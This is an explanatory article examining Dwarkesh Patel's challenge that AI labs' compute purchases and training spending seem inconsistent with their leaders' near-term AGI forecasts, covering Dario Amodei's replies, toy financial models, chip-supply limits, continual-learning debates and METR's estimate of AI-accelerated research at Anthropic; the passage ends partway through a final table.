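# Dwarkesh Patel's challenge to AI labs: if AGI is imminent, why don't they act like it?

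## What did Patel ask, and what can a company's behaviour show about its beliefs?

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, which features long interviews, many with AI company leaders and researchers, and writes essays about how fast AI is advancing. In both, he has repeatedly argued that AI companies' behaviour doesn't match their leaders' forecasts. The leaders predict machines that could do most human intellectual work within a few years, but Patel thought the companies' spending and their customers' purchases would make more sense if those machines were much further off. He posed the best-known version of this challenge in February 2026, when he asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, why a company with Amodei's expectations was not buying far more computing capacity.

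Patel comes to this as an interviewer and not as a researcher, though his essays have reached the people he writes about: he teased Amodei that other podcast hosts kept putting one of them to him. He is no relation of Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and appears on the show about once a year. ("We're not actually related," Patel told listeners in August 2026.)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) used the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs as a working test for AGI. Amodei prefers the term "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of an AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most fields and works autonomously. Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI, which they often measure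 by the electric power it draws.

### What Amodei had forecast

Amodei introduced the idea of a "country of geniuses" in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled writing that such AI might come in 2026, maybe 2027. He called this a hunch and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. Anthropic's forecast was late 2026 or early 2027. Patel read out the company's description of AI with intellectual capabilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" and the ability to navigate the interfaces people use for digital work.

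In the interview Amodei attached different odds to different claims.

| What Amodei expected | By when | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|
| A country of geniuses in a data center | Within ten years | 90%; later in the conversation, 95% or 99% |
| The same | Within one to three years | A hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing" |
| AI that does software engineering from end to end | Within one or two years | Very confident, barring shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan |
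| Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Before 2030 | Found it hard to see this not happening |

Amodei's estimates do not quite fit together. When the talk turned to compute, he said he had "very high conviction" that the technology would arrive "within a few years", which sounds more confident than a 50% chance of arrival in one to three years. He never said how likely he thought it was to arrive in the fourth or fifth year. This matters when testing his behaviour against his beliefs, because how much compute he should buy depends heavily on which estimate he was acting on.

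He also distinguished between when the technology would arrive and when it would make money. He said economic diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households once it exists, might take a year or two after the geniuses appeared. He could "stretch it to five years", though he doubted it would take that long.

### How the question took shape

Patel first asked about AI companies' customers rather than the companies themselves. In 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel asked why such a model would be unable to "substitute for human involvement in the economy". Amodei answered that its skill might still fall short of what the best experts need, and that firms run into "mysterious frictions"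 when they try to fit a chatbot into their work. In 2026 Patel granted that the forecast had been right but said he was still unsatisfied. He had assumed that such a model would automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not.

By February 2024, Patel was asking about the decisions of a lab, the usual word for a company that trains the most advanced models. In *Demis Hassabis — Scaling, superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, AlphaFold*, Patel (2024) spoke with Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about Gemini, its new family of models. "Why not immediately make it one order of magnitude bigger if scaling works?" Patel asked. Scaling is the tendency of models to improve as developers add compute and data. Hassabis answered that only so much compute fits in one data center and that researchers have to readjust the training recipe at each new size, so a tenfold jump is about the most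 they would want between generations. Patel also asked why these systems had not yet "automated large sections of the economy".

The closest earlier version of the question to Amodei came a year later, in February 2025, when Patel interviewed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*. Nadella said the real benchmark for AI was the world economy growing at 10% a year. Patel calculated that, on a world economy of about $100 trillion, this would mean an extra $10 trillion of output every year, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion. "Shouldn't you be doing like $800 billion?" Nadella replied that supply and demand have to meet at some point, and that he watched revenue from inference (running finished models for users) as a check on how much to build. When Patel objected that the builders of the railways had not waited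 for ticket sales, Nadella replied, "There was a lot of money lost."

Nadella, however, had made no forecast that his spending could contradict. He offered 10% growth as a standard for judging AI, and dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A modest budget was consistent with those views. The same question is a stronger challenge to someone who has published a date for AGI.

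In April 2025, Patel (2025) raised two more arguments of this kind, both as open questions, in *Questions about the Future of AI*. He cited Amodei's remark that labs were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning, the training of a model by trial and reward, while they spent hundreds of millions on the base model. If the technique was so valuable, Patel asked, why not spend a similar amount on it? He also asked why call centers had not yet laid off their workers, and whether this was a sign that human jobs are much harder to automate than one would naively think. That June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) suggested that the missing ability was continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience on the job, as an employee does over months.

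In his December 2025 essay, Patel turned his questions into assertions. Labs were paying outside firms to build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, to train models in skills like web browsing and using Excel. Patel argued that this training would be unnecessary if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, and concluded that "the labs' actions hint at a world view" in which models continue to generalize poorly. He also argued that businesses would spend trillions of dollars a year on AGI, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages, and that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off". This overstates the gap. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and ten thousand times that is $100 trillion, which is the whole world economy by Patel's own figure. Three orders of magnitude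 would be closer, though that is still a very large gap.

Patel's two December arguments support different conclusions. Customers' purchases are evidence of how useful the models are now, whatever anyone at a lab believes, while the things labs spend money on are evidence of what the labs expect. Patel moves quickly between the arguments, but a reader can accept one without the other. Someone might agree that low revenue shows today's models are far from AGI (Amodei said "I don't believe we're basically at AGI") and still expect the gap to close within two years.

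### What he put to Amodei, and what he did not

In the February 2026 interview, Patel started from Amodei's remark to DealBook two months earlier that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel had trouble reconciling this caution, which he called "rational if you have more moderate timelines", with what Amodei said about the pace of progress. Anthropic had also told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, and Patel asked whether that wouldn't be exactly the time to reinvest everything in a bigger country of geniuses.

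Elsewhere in the conversation, he returned to the reinforcement learning environments and also pressed Amodei on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. If coding models were already speeding up their makers' research so much, he asked, why had the lab with the best one not pulled ahead, instead of the leaders "shifting around the podium every few months"? Amodei answered that the speed-up was still small, perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier, and only just beginning to matter.

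Patel also asked whether charging by usage would still make sense once AI could fully replace a remote worker, but he left the question open and drew no conclusion about Anthropic's beliefs from its pricing. He discussed his own hiring but not the labs'. He still employed people for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, because a model did a seven-out-of-ten job and he had no way to coach it into doing better.

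Patel's point was that Amodei's worldview seemed compatible with that of somebody who thinks the world is "like 10 years away" from AI that generates trillions of dollars of value. He told Amodei that he was not himself predicting a country of geniuses within two years, or arguing that Anthropic should buy the compute on that basis. He thought Amodei's caution made sense because he himself saw the goal as hard and distant. In his December essay, he had put AGI "in the next decade or two" and described himself in the subtitle as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

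Amodei flatly rejected this, saying, "That's just not my view." The slowest path he found plausible had the geniuses arriving in 2028 and the trillions by 2030. But Patel's ten years are a claim about value, and Amodei had already allowed that value might lag the technology. He mentioned a lag of five years, though he doubted it would be that long. Added to three years for the technology, that lag would put the trillions eight years away, in 2034. In that case, the two men would be close on when the money arrives but still far apart on when the capability does.

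### Reading beliefs from choices

Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what someone wants or believes from what they choose rather than what they say. Patel did not use the phrase in the December essay or when pressing Amodei, but it fairly describes his reasoning about the labs. The approach is appealing because an executive who is raising money has reasons to talk up the future, and a forecast costs nothing, while a data center contract costs a great deal.

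A choice depends on aims and constraints as well as beliefs, so it can't show by itself what someone believes. Suppose a woman tells her friends that she will be promoted within three years, but stays in her small flat instead of taking out a mortgage on a large house. Her friends can't tell why from that choice alone. She may doubt the promotion more than she admits. She may be sure of the promotion but unsure how soon the bigger salary will follow, or she may expect both but be unwilling to risk losing her home if they come a year late. It's also possible that the bank won't lend her the money, or that nobody nearby is selling.

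Staying in the flat can be weak evidence of what she believes. Suppose buying the house brings her a gain *G* if the raise comes in time and a loss *L* if it does not, and let *p* be the probability she gives to its coming in time. Buying is worth it on average only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If losing the home would be four times as bad as gaining the house would be good, she should buy only when she is more than 80% sure. She would therefore stay in the flat whether she gave the raise a 50% chance or a 5% chance. Her friends can infer only that her confidence is below 80%, and only if they know how she weighs the loss and that she could have got the mortgage.

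Amodei's position was much like hers. He gave even odds of AGI within one to three years, so he should turn down any bet on that window that would lose more if wrong than it would gain if right. His restraint is therefore what we should expect from someone who holds those odds. He also gave a 90% chance of AGI within ten years, but that doesn't change the reasoning if the bills come due in the second or third year.

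AI companies have also faced real constraints. In April 2024, Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, what the company would pursue with ten times the budget (Zuckerberg and Patel, 2024, *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*). Zuckerberg answered that it would probably build bigger clusters of chips if it could get the energy. He said that nobody had yet built a single data center drawing a gigawatt, and that permits for power plants and transmission lines take years. Meta's spending that year was therefore an imperfect measure of Zuckerberg's faith in AI, because it also depended partly on how quickly American energy projects could get permits.

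A company's behaviour is still evidence of its beliefs. A cautious purchase suggests long timelines to the extent that a company with long timelines would be more likely to make it than one with short timelines. An outsider can make that comparison more accurately by learning what limits the company's purchases, for example by asking. Amodei told Patel that he had fairly little doubt about the technology and much more about how quickly revenue would follow, and that a company that bought for the fastest case and was wrong by a single year would go bankrupt. He also said that $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 could not be bought at any price, because "there isn't that much in the world". The labs' spending on reinforcement learning environments needs a different explanation, because fear of bankruptcy is no reason to buy something that Patel thinks they should not need.

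## Why would a lab that expects AGI soon not buy all the compute it can?

Amodei's doubts about when revenue would arrive mattered so much because a lab has to order its data centers before it knows when the revenue will come. Building or reserving one takes a year or two, so in February 2026 Anthropic was deciding how much compute it would have in 2027. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told Patel "It actually all fits together," referring to his caution and his forecasts.

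Amodei had made the same argument before Patel raised the question. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, he called the range of revenues Anthropic might earn the "cone of uncertainty", according to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a report from the event in the newsletter Sources. He did not know whether the company would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, and he wanted its purchases to be safe "even in the 10th percentile scenario", one worse than nine out of ten possible outcomes. Even $50 billion is half of what another year of tenfold growth would have brought.

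### What a wrong guess would cost

Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei told Patel that trusting this trend would mean committing to buy $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold would also bankrupt it.

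In a made-up example, half of a lab's compute serves customers, and each dollar spent on that half supports up to $3 of revenue, a ratio Amodei used later in the interview. The other half goes to research and earns nothing that year. The lab can buy either $1 trillion of compute, enough to serve $1.5 trillion of demand, or $300 billion, enough to serve $450 billion.

| Yearly demand from customers | Result after buying $1 trillion | Result after buying $300 billion |
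|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (growth stays tenfold) | 0 | +$150 billion |
| $250 billion (growth is fivefold) | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth comes a year late) | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

The larger purchase does worse in every row and would do better only if demand passed $1.15 trillion. The smaller purchase could still lose $200 billion, more than six times the $30 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in early 2026.

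A lab certain of $1 trillion in demand would maximize profit by buying about $667 billion of compute, just enough to serve that demand, and would make about $333 billion. When demand is uncertain, each extra dollar of compute brings in $1.50 if customers want it and nothing if they don't, so on average it is profitable only if the chance of that demand is above two in three. Amodei's roughly even odds are below that threshold, even before counting the added harm of bankruptcy.

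The illustration leaves out that a lab with too much compute could rent some of it to others. This would help a great deal if that lab alone had grown less than expected, but much less if demand for AI were weaker than expected everywhere, because other labs would be trying to rent out their spare chips too.

### Would the geniuses ever be short of work?

Patel replied that weak demand from outside customers would not limit what a real country of geniuses could earn. He told Amodei he would "happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute" to run one. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. If slow clinical trials held those companies up, the lab could put the geniuses to work on AI research, where Amodei himself expected the gains to reinforce each other. By this argument, the compute shown as idle in the table's lower rows would be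 earning money.

In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (July 2026), Patel calculated that if one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at engineers' current pay. That is about fifteen times the market price, and a lab earning that much per chip would have little trouble paying for its chips.

Amodei asked whether a lab would gain substantially more from $1 trillion a year of compute than from $300 billion. Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the bigger buyer might go bankrupt first. He also asked what would happen if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

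That last reply is Amodei's best, because Patel's rejoinder only works once the geniuses exist. If they arrive a year late, the lab has an enormous bill and only the revenue from ordinary models to pay it with, and those models can't found companies. But the reply weakens Amodei's original distinction between doubt about revenue, which he said was his main doubt, and doubt about the technology, which he had "pretty strong confidence" would not be off by much. If Patel is right about what geniuses could earn, most of the doubt about revenue goes away, and the case for caution has to rest on doubt about when the technology will arrive. Amodei can consistently be both confident and cautious, provided his "high conviction" didn't extend to the exact year, because a forecast error of one year is small but would be ruinous under a five-year contract.

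The point about competitors is harder to answer, because if AI does speed up AI research, a lab with three times the compute might gain a permanent lead, and a cautious rival would stay solvent but lose. Amodei's policy makes sense if a lab can survive falling a little behind. He did not argue for that in the exchange, although his view that the industry will have three or four lasting competitors implies it.

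### How much compute was there to buy?

Patel then asked whether Anthropic shouldn't want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 even if the geniuses took three years, Amodei's slowest forecast. Amodei responded with a projection for the whole industry, doing the sums in his head. He thought the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026, that this would roughly triple each year, and that each gigawatt would cost $10–15 billion a year. "You're getting multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029," he concluded.

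The table shows the results of multiplying his figures together, next to the estimates Dylan Patel gave Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*.

| Year | Amodei: gigawatts added | Yearly cost of Amodei's additions | Dylan Patel: gigawatts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $0.1–0.2 trillion | 30 |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $0.3–0.6 trillion | 50 |
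| 2028 | about 100 | $1–1.5 trillion | about 70 |
| 2029 | about 300 | $3–4.5 trillion | 90–100 |

By Amodei's own numbers, the bill reaches several trillion dollars in 2029, not 2028. Even including the capacity added in 2026 and 2027, the 2028 total is only between $1.4 trillion and $2.3 trillion.

Dylan Patel's estimates start higher and grow more slowly, largely because of the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools. These tools print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In March 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that it takes about three and a half of them to make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips each year. He expected the world to have about 700 by the end of the decade. That would be enough for 200 gigawatts a year, even if chipmakers used none of them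 for phone or laptop chips, so Amodei's 300 gigawatts in 2029 looks out of reach.

These limits support Amodei's other reply. He imagined Dwarkesh Patel asking for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and said nobody could supply it. At Amodei's prices, $10 trillion would rent 130–200 gigawatts for five years, more than Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add in any year through 2029.

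An industry-wide shortage doesn't settle how much compute one company could have bought. "That's for the industry," Patel said of the projection. He guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year. Amodei said these numbers were too small but would not give the real ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at around 10–15% at the end of 2025. A lab with that share of Amodei's 2029 additions would pay roughly $300 billion to $700 billion a year for them, well short of trillions.

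Much of the industry's spending also came from companies whose leaders had not made Amodei's forecast. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasted Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American AI infrastructure with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone and Alphabet's to spend up to $185 billion. The comparison is rough because Amazon and Google rent some of what they build to Anthropic. Patel asked what one lab's purchases implied about its beliefs, and an industry total doesn't show that.

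### Why plan to make a profit in 2028?

When Patel asked why Anthropic would take profits in 2028 and not reinvest everything, Amodei answered that profit in his industry results mostly from forecasting errors. A lab buys compute before it knows the demand. If it underestimates demand, customers use compute it had meant for research, and it makes more money than planned. If it overestimates demand, it has plenty of compute for research but makes a loss.

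Patel asked whether Anthropic was forecasting a profit because it was "systematically underinvesting in compute". Amodei said no. In his toy model, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. A lab that forecasts demand perfectly in this model is profitable every year.

Patel thought a lab that believed in fast progress would give research more than half of its compute and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that research has logarithmic returns, meaning that multiplying spending by the same factor always adds the same amount of capability. Going from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies spending by 1.4, so it buys the same improvement as going from $5 billion to $7 billion, at ten times the price. If the lab takes the extra $20 billion of compute away from paying customers,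 it also loses $60 billion of revenue, which turns its $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss.

"I feel strange that I'm convincing Dario to believe in AI progress," Patel said. He added that even diminishing returns "on a genius could be quite high", which seems right. The logarithm describes how capability grows with spending, not how much the next step in capability is worth. A small step could be worth a lot of money if it meant that a model no longer needed a human to check its work. Amodei himself forecasts that the geniuses will lift revenue from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions.

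Dylan Patel's account of the labs in August also fits Dwarkesh Patel's view better. He said they had been putting about 60% of their compute into research and training and 40% into serving customers. He expected the research share to rise even as each megawatt used to serve customers earned more, because the labs' executives and boards would rather "go build AGI" than pay dividends. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who had warned that his 50% was a stylized figure and would vary, but it does suggest that diminishing returns were not holding research back much.

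A simpler defense of the 2028 plan is that a lab whose income grows much faster than the supply of compute will tend to become profitable whatever it believes about AGI, unless its suppliers raise their prices enough to take the difference. The figures for this defense come from Patel's July post, where he observed that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while the labs' compute only tripled. He attributed 1.4 times of that growth to better chips, 1.2 times to new factories and 1.8 times to production that used to go to other devices, and thought the last of these would start to run out by the end of 2027.

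### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Amodei's doubts about revenue depend on his claim that even superb AI will take time to spread through the economy. Patel had called this kind of argument "cope" in his December 2025 essay, meaning that people use it to avoid admitting what the models can't do, and he repeated the charge to Amodei. An AI worker, he argued, could read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes, and every copy could use what the others had learned. Employers would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, since each copy of a good model is as good as the first. Companies pay human workers more than $50 trillion a year worldwide despite the trouble of hiring them. If AI were as capable as those people, Patel said, companies should adopt it faster than they hire people.

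Amodei's counterexample was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can start using right away. Start-ups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. At a big company, it has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews, and an executive who has decided to spend $50 million must explain to people two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. He told Patel that big companies were still adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and pointed to Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth. He thought even a country of geniuses would be a compelling product but not "an infinitely compelling product", with revenue growing perhaps three to ten times a year.

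The start-up and the bank are buying the same model, so a lack of capability can't explain why the bank is slower. That is good evidence that diffusion takes time, but it points to a delay of months and gives little support to the five years that Amodei was willing to entertain. Patel's hiring comparison also has a weakness. A new employee usually steps into an existing job, with a manager and permissions designed for a person, while a company that wants to hand a whole department to AI has to redesign the department. Patel had already answered this objection in his December essay by citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled immigrants manage to fit into an unfamiliar economy and that AGI could do whatever they do. This argument is persuasive about AGI, but much less so about the models that companies were buying in 2026.

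Patel and Amodei were closer on diffusion than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that it would cause "a slight slowdown". He was criticizing people who say that we would basically have AGI already if only companies would adopt it, which Amodei does not believe. But even a slight slowdown can cause huge losses for someone ordering data centers. In the bottom row of the first table, demand arrives a year late and the big buyer loses $900 billion. So Patel can be right that diffusion doesn't explain why AI earned so little in 2025, and Amodei can still be right that it makes a trillion-dollar order reckless.

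A lab's revenue can also fall short of the value its AI creates. Dylan Patel said in August that users were keeping most of the gains. He believed, for example, that the trading firm Jane Street was making far more from the models than Anthropic made from selling to it. Even if AI geniuses spread instantly, the lab might keep only a modest share of the value they create, unless it went into business for itself as Patel proposed.

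### Was the caution a mistake?

In the March interview, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had "screwed the pooch" on compute compared with OpenAI, which had signed enormous deals early. He said Anthropic now had to use lower-quality suppliers and pay more, and that some AI labs, which he did not name, had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to deploy. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by May, Amodei was blaming the company's "difficulties with compute" on growth far beyond the tenfold it had planned for.

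That is a judgment on the bet, and Patel had been asking about the beliefs behind it. He complained in March that listeners had mocked him for urging a chief executive to gamble the company, when all he had meant was that "internally, his statements are inconsistent." (He did add that, by then, the revenue was there to justify buying more.)

The details of Dylan Patel's criticism partly support Amodei. OpenAI's bold buying had nearly reached the limits Amodei described. Dylan Patel said suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and agreed only after it raised more money. He also expected Anthropic, despite buying late, to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, only slightly behind OpenAI, though with thinner margins on the extra capacity.

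## Do the gaps in how AI learns show that AGI is far off?

Labs pay outside firms to teach their models Excel. Patel's explanation was that the labs expect models to keep lacking continual learning, the gap he had described in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Fear of bankruptcy can't explain these payments.

### Learning the saxophone from notes

By then Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to help produce his show. The models rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and drafted passages of essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. A new employee might start at the same level but, unlike the models, would improve over the following months.

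A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes instructions based on what went wrong, and gives them to the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student would learn that way, however good the instructions became. Yet users can teach a model only by rewriting its instructions.

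Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Claude Code compresses a long session into a summary to try to keep what the model has learned. Patel found that after the compression, it would undo an optimization he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

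Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even if AI progress stalled, companies would automate white-collar work within five years, because it is easy to collect data on each kind of task. Patel thought that in that case less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected models to do many of the tasks but not to replace most of the employees, because models can't build up context the way a job requires.

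He then gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from end to end by 2028, including chasing people for missing receipts, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He based both dates on rough analogies. AI's use of computers seemed to be at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, and GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2. 2032 was seven years away, and GPT-1 had come out seven years earlier.

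Neither date is very distant, and Patel admitted that he was forecasting "a pretty wild world within a relatively short amount of time." He also thought the chance of AGI in any given year would drop after 2030, when labs could no longer more than quadruple their training compute each year. So his essay was an argument against AGI within two or three years, but only weak evidence against AGI within seven.

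### A gap of kind or of degree?

Two forecasters answered Patel in replies published with the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 but thought he had misdescribed the gap. Greenblatt suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can work the same way. Models do this worse because they judge their own work poorly and learn less from each attempt, which researchers call low sample efficiency. Both weaknesses were shrinking. He thought some fine-tuning would probably get models to do Patel's podcast chores well, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

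Greenblatt also put the milestones in a different order. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while labs would soon use 10²⁷ to train a model, or roughly 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as much as a top human from the same amount of computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expected such a model to be hard to build, and thought labs would probably automate AI research first, using brute force to make up for inefficient learning.

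Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about taxes. But he gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected AI to program better than the best humans by early 2028. He thought such AI would speed up research so much that an invention "intuitively" expected in 2032 could arrive in late 2028.

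In February 2026, Amodei doubted that the lack of continual learning was a barrier. He told Patel that training on a wide range of tasks, combined with a long context (the text a model can take in at once), might produce most of what he calls a "country of geniuses" without continual learning. A context of a million tokens, or word fragments, holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks, so a model could read a new hire's background material every time it started work. He also saw a good chance that labs would solve continual learning within a year or two.

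A long context helps only with knowledge that somebody has written down. That suits programming, where the code records most of the earlier work. But Patel's editors learned what his audience likes by noticing many small things, and he doubted that a text summary could capture them.

### Why train a model to use Excel?

In December 2025, Patel argued that the gap poses a dilemma for anyone who expects AGI soon. If models will soon learn on the job, the labs' spending on reinforcement learning environments is pointless. If they won't, AGI is not imminent.

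Amodei replied in the February interview that the tasks matter for their variety. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalized poorly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and could do things nobody had trained it to do. He expected reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as training expanded from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. On this view, training a model to use Excel also helps prepare it for other kinds of work.

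Patel had questioned that comparison in December. He argued that training on text had improved models along a smooth, public trend across several orders of magnitude of compute, while reinforcement learning had no such published trend. He cited researcher Toby Ord's estimate that matching the gain of one GPT generation would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning compute. His doubt was reasonable, but it concerns whether the labs' plan will work. A lab that believes in the plan will buy the environments, so buying them doesn't indicate pessimism.

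Teaching a common skill once is also more efficient than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepted this for browsers and terminals, but said that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. His example came from a dinner where a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that other biology labs prepare their slides differently, and that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task. This is a good argument that environments can't replace learning on the job. But it doesn't show that an AI lab buying them has given up on such learning. A firm can hire accountants who already know Excel and still expect them to learn at work.

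A lab also needs income before AGI arrives. Suppose a training environment costs $1 million and the improved model earns an extra $200,000 a month. The environment pays for itself in five months, so the lab should buy it unless it expects models to pick up the skill unaided before then. That holds whether the lab expects AGI in two years or twenty. Patel came closest to this point when he said that nobody needs to teach a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills to "automate Ilya", using OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as a stand-in for any top AI researcher. That is true, but revenue from the PowerPoint skills may fund the work of automating AI research.

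The first half of the dilemma therefore works only against a lab that expects human-like learning within months, not one that expects AGI in two or three years. The second half depends on whether AI could reach AGI by a route that doesn't begin with learning on the job. Patel later changed his mind on that question.

### From "super implausible" to 2030

Some of the people Patel argued with expected labs to build a superhuman AI researcher by crude training, then have a million copies of it work out how to learn from experience. In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that in 2030 the labs would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars without having reached AGI.

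In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, Patel (2026) argued for a route very close to the one he had dismissed. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027, it would match or beat the best experts in every field.

AI's progress in mathematics had done much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Ord had objected that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to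 do either of those things.

He thought this limitation would matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new ideas. AI labs want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and a method that works is valuable even if nobody knows why. Patel's example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central idea, attention, was already in use, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had told him that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years sooner. A tireless system that knows every neighboring field might find such combinations quickly. But the example benefits from hindsight, because anyone looking back from 2026 knows which of the many ideas of 2015 were worth combining.

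In December 2025 Patel treated learning as a deep puzzle that needed an insight, but by November 2026 he expected a very large number of well-scored experiments to solve it.

He also cited the use of AI inside the labs. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth using, but they don't measure how much faster the models are improving as a result.

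### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure that. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

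The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. By that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8), but the result depends on the method used. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI was raising the pace by around 70%. Amodei had described a 15–20% speed-up in February, though he may have meant something narrower.

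Patel's 2032 date helps show what these figures could mean if we assume that human-like learning was seven years of ordinary research away in June 2025, and that research has moved at a faster but constant pace since October 2025.

| Pace since October 2025 | Source of the figure | When the seven years' work would be done |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | Late 2031 |
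| 1.4 times | Including models from all developers | Mid-2030 |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate | Spring 2029 |
| 2.9 times | Highest of the alternatives | Early 2028 |

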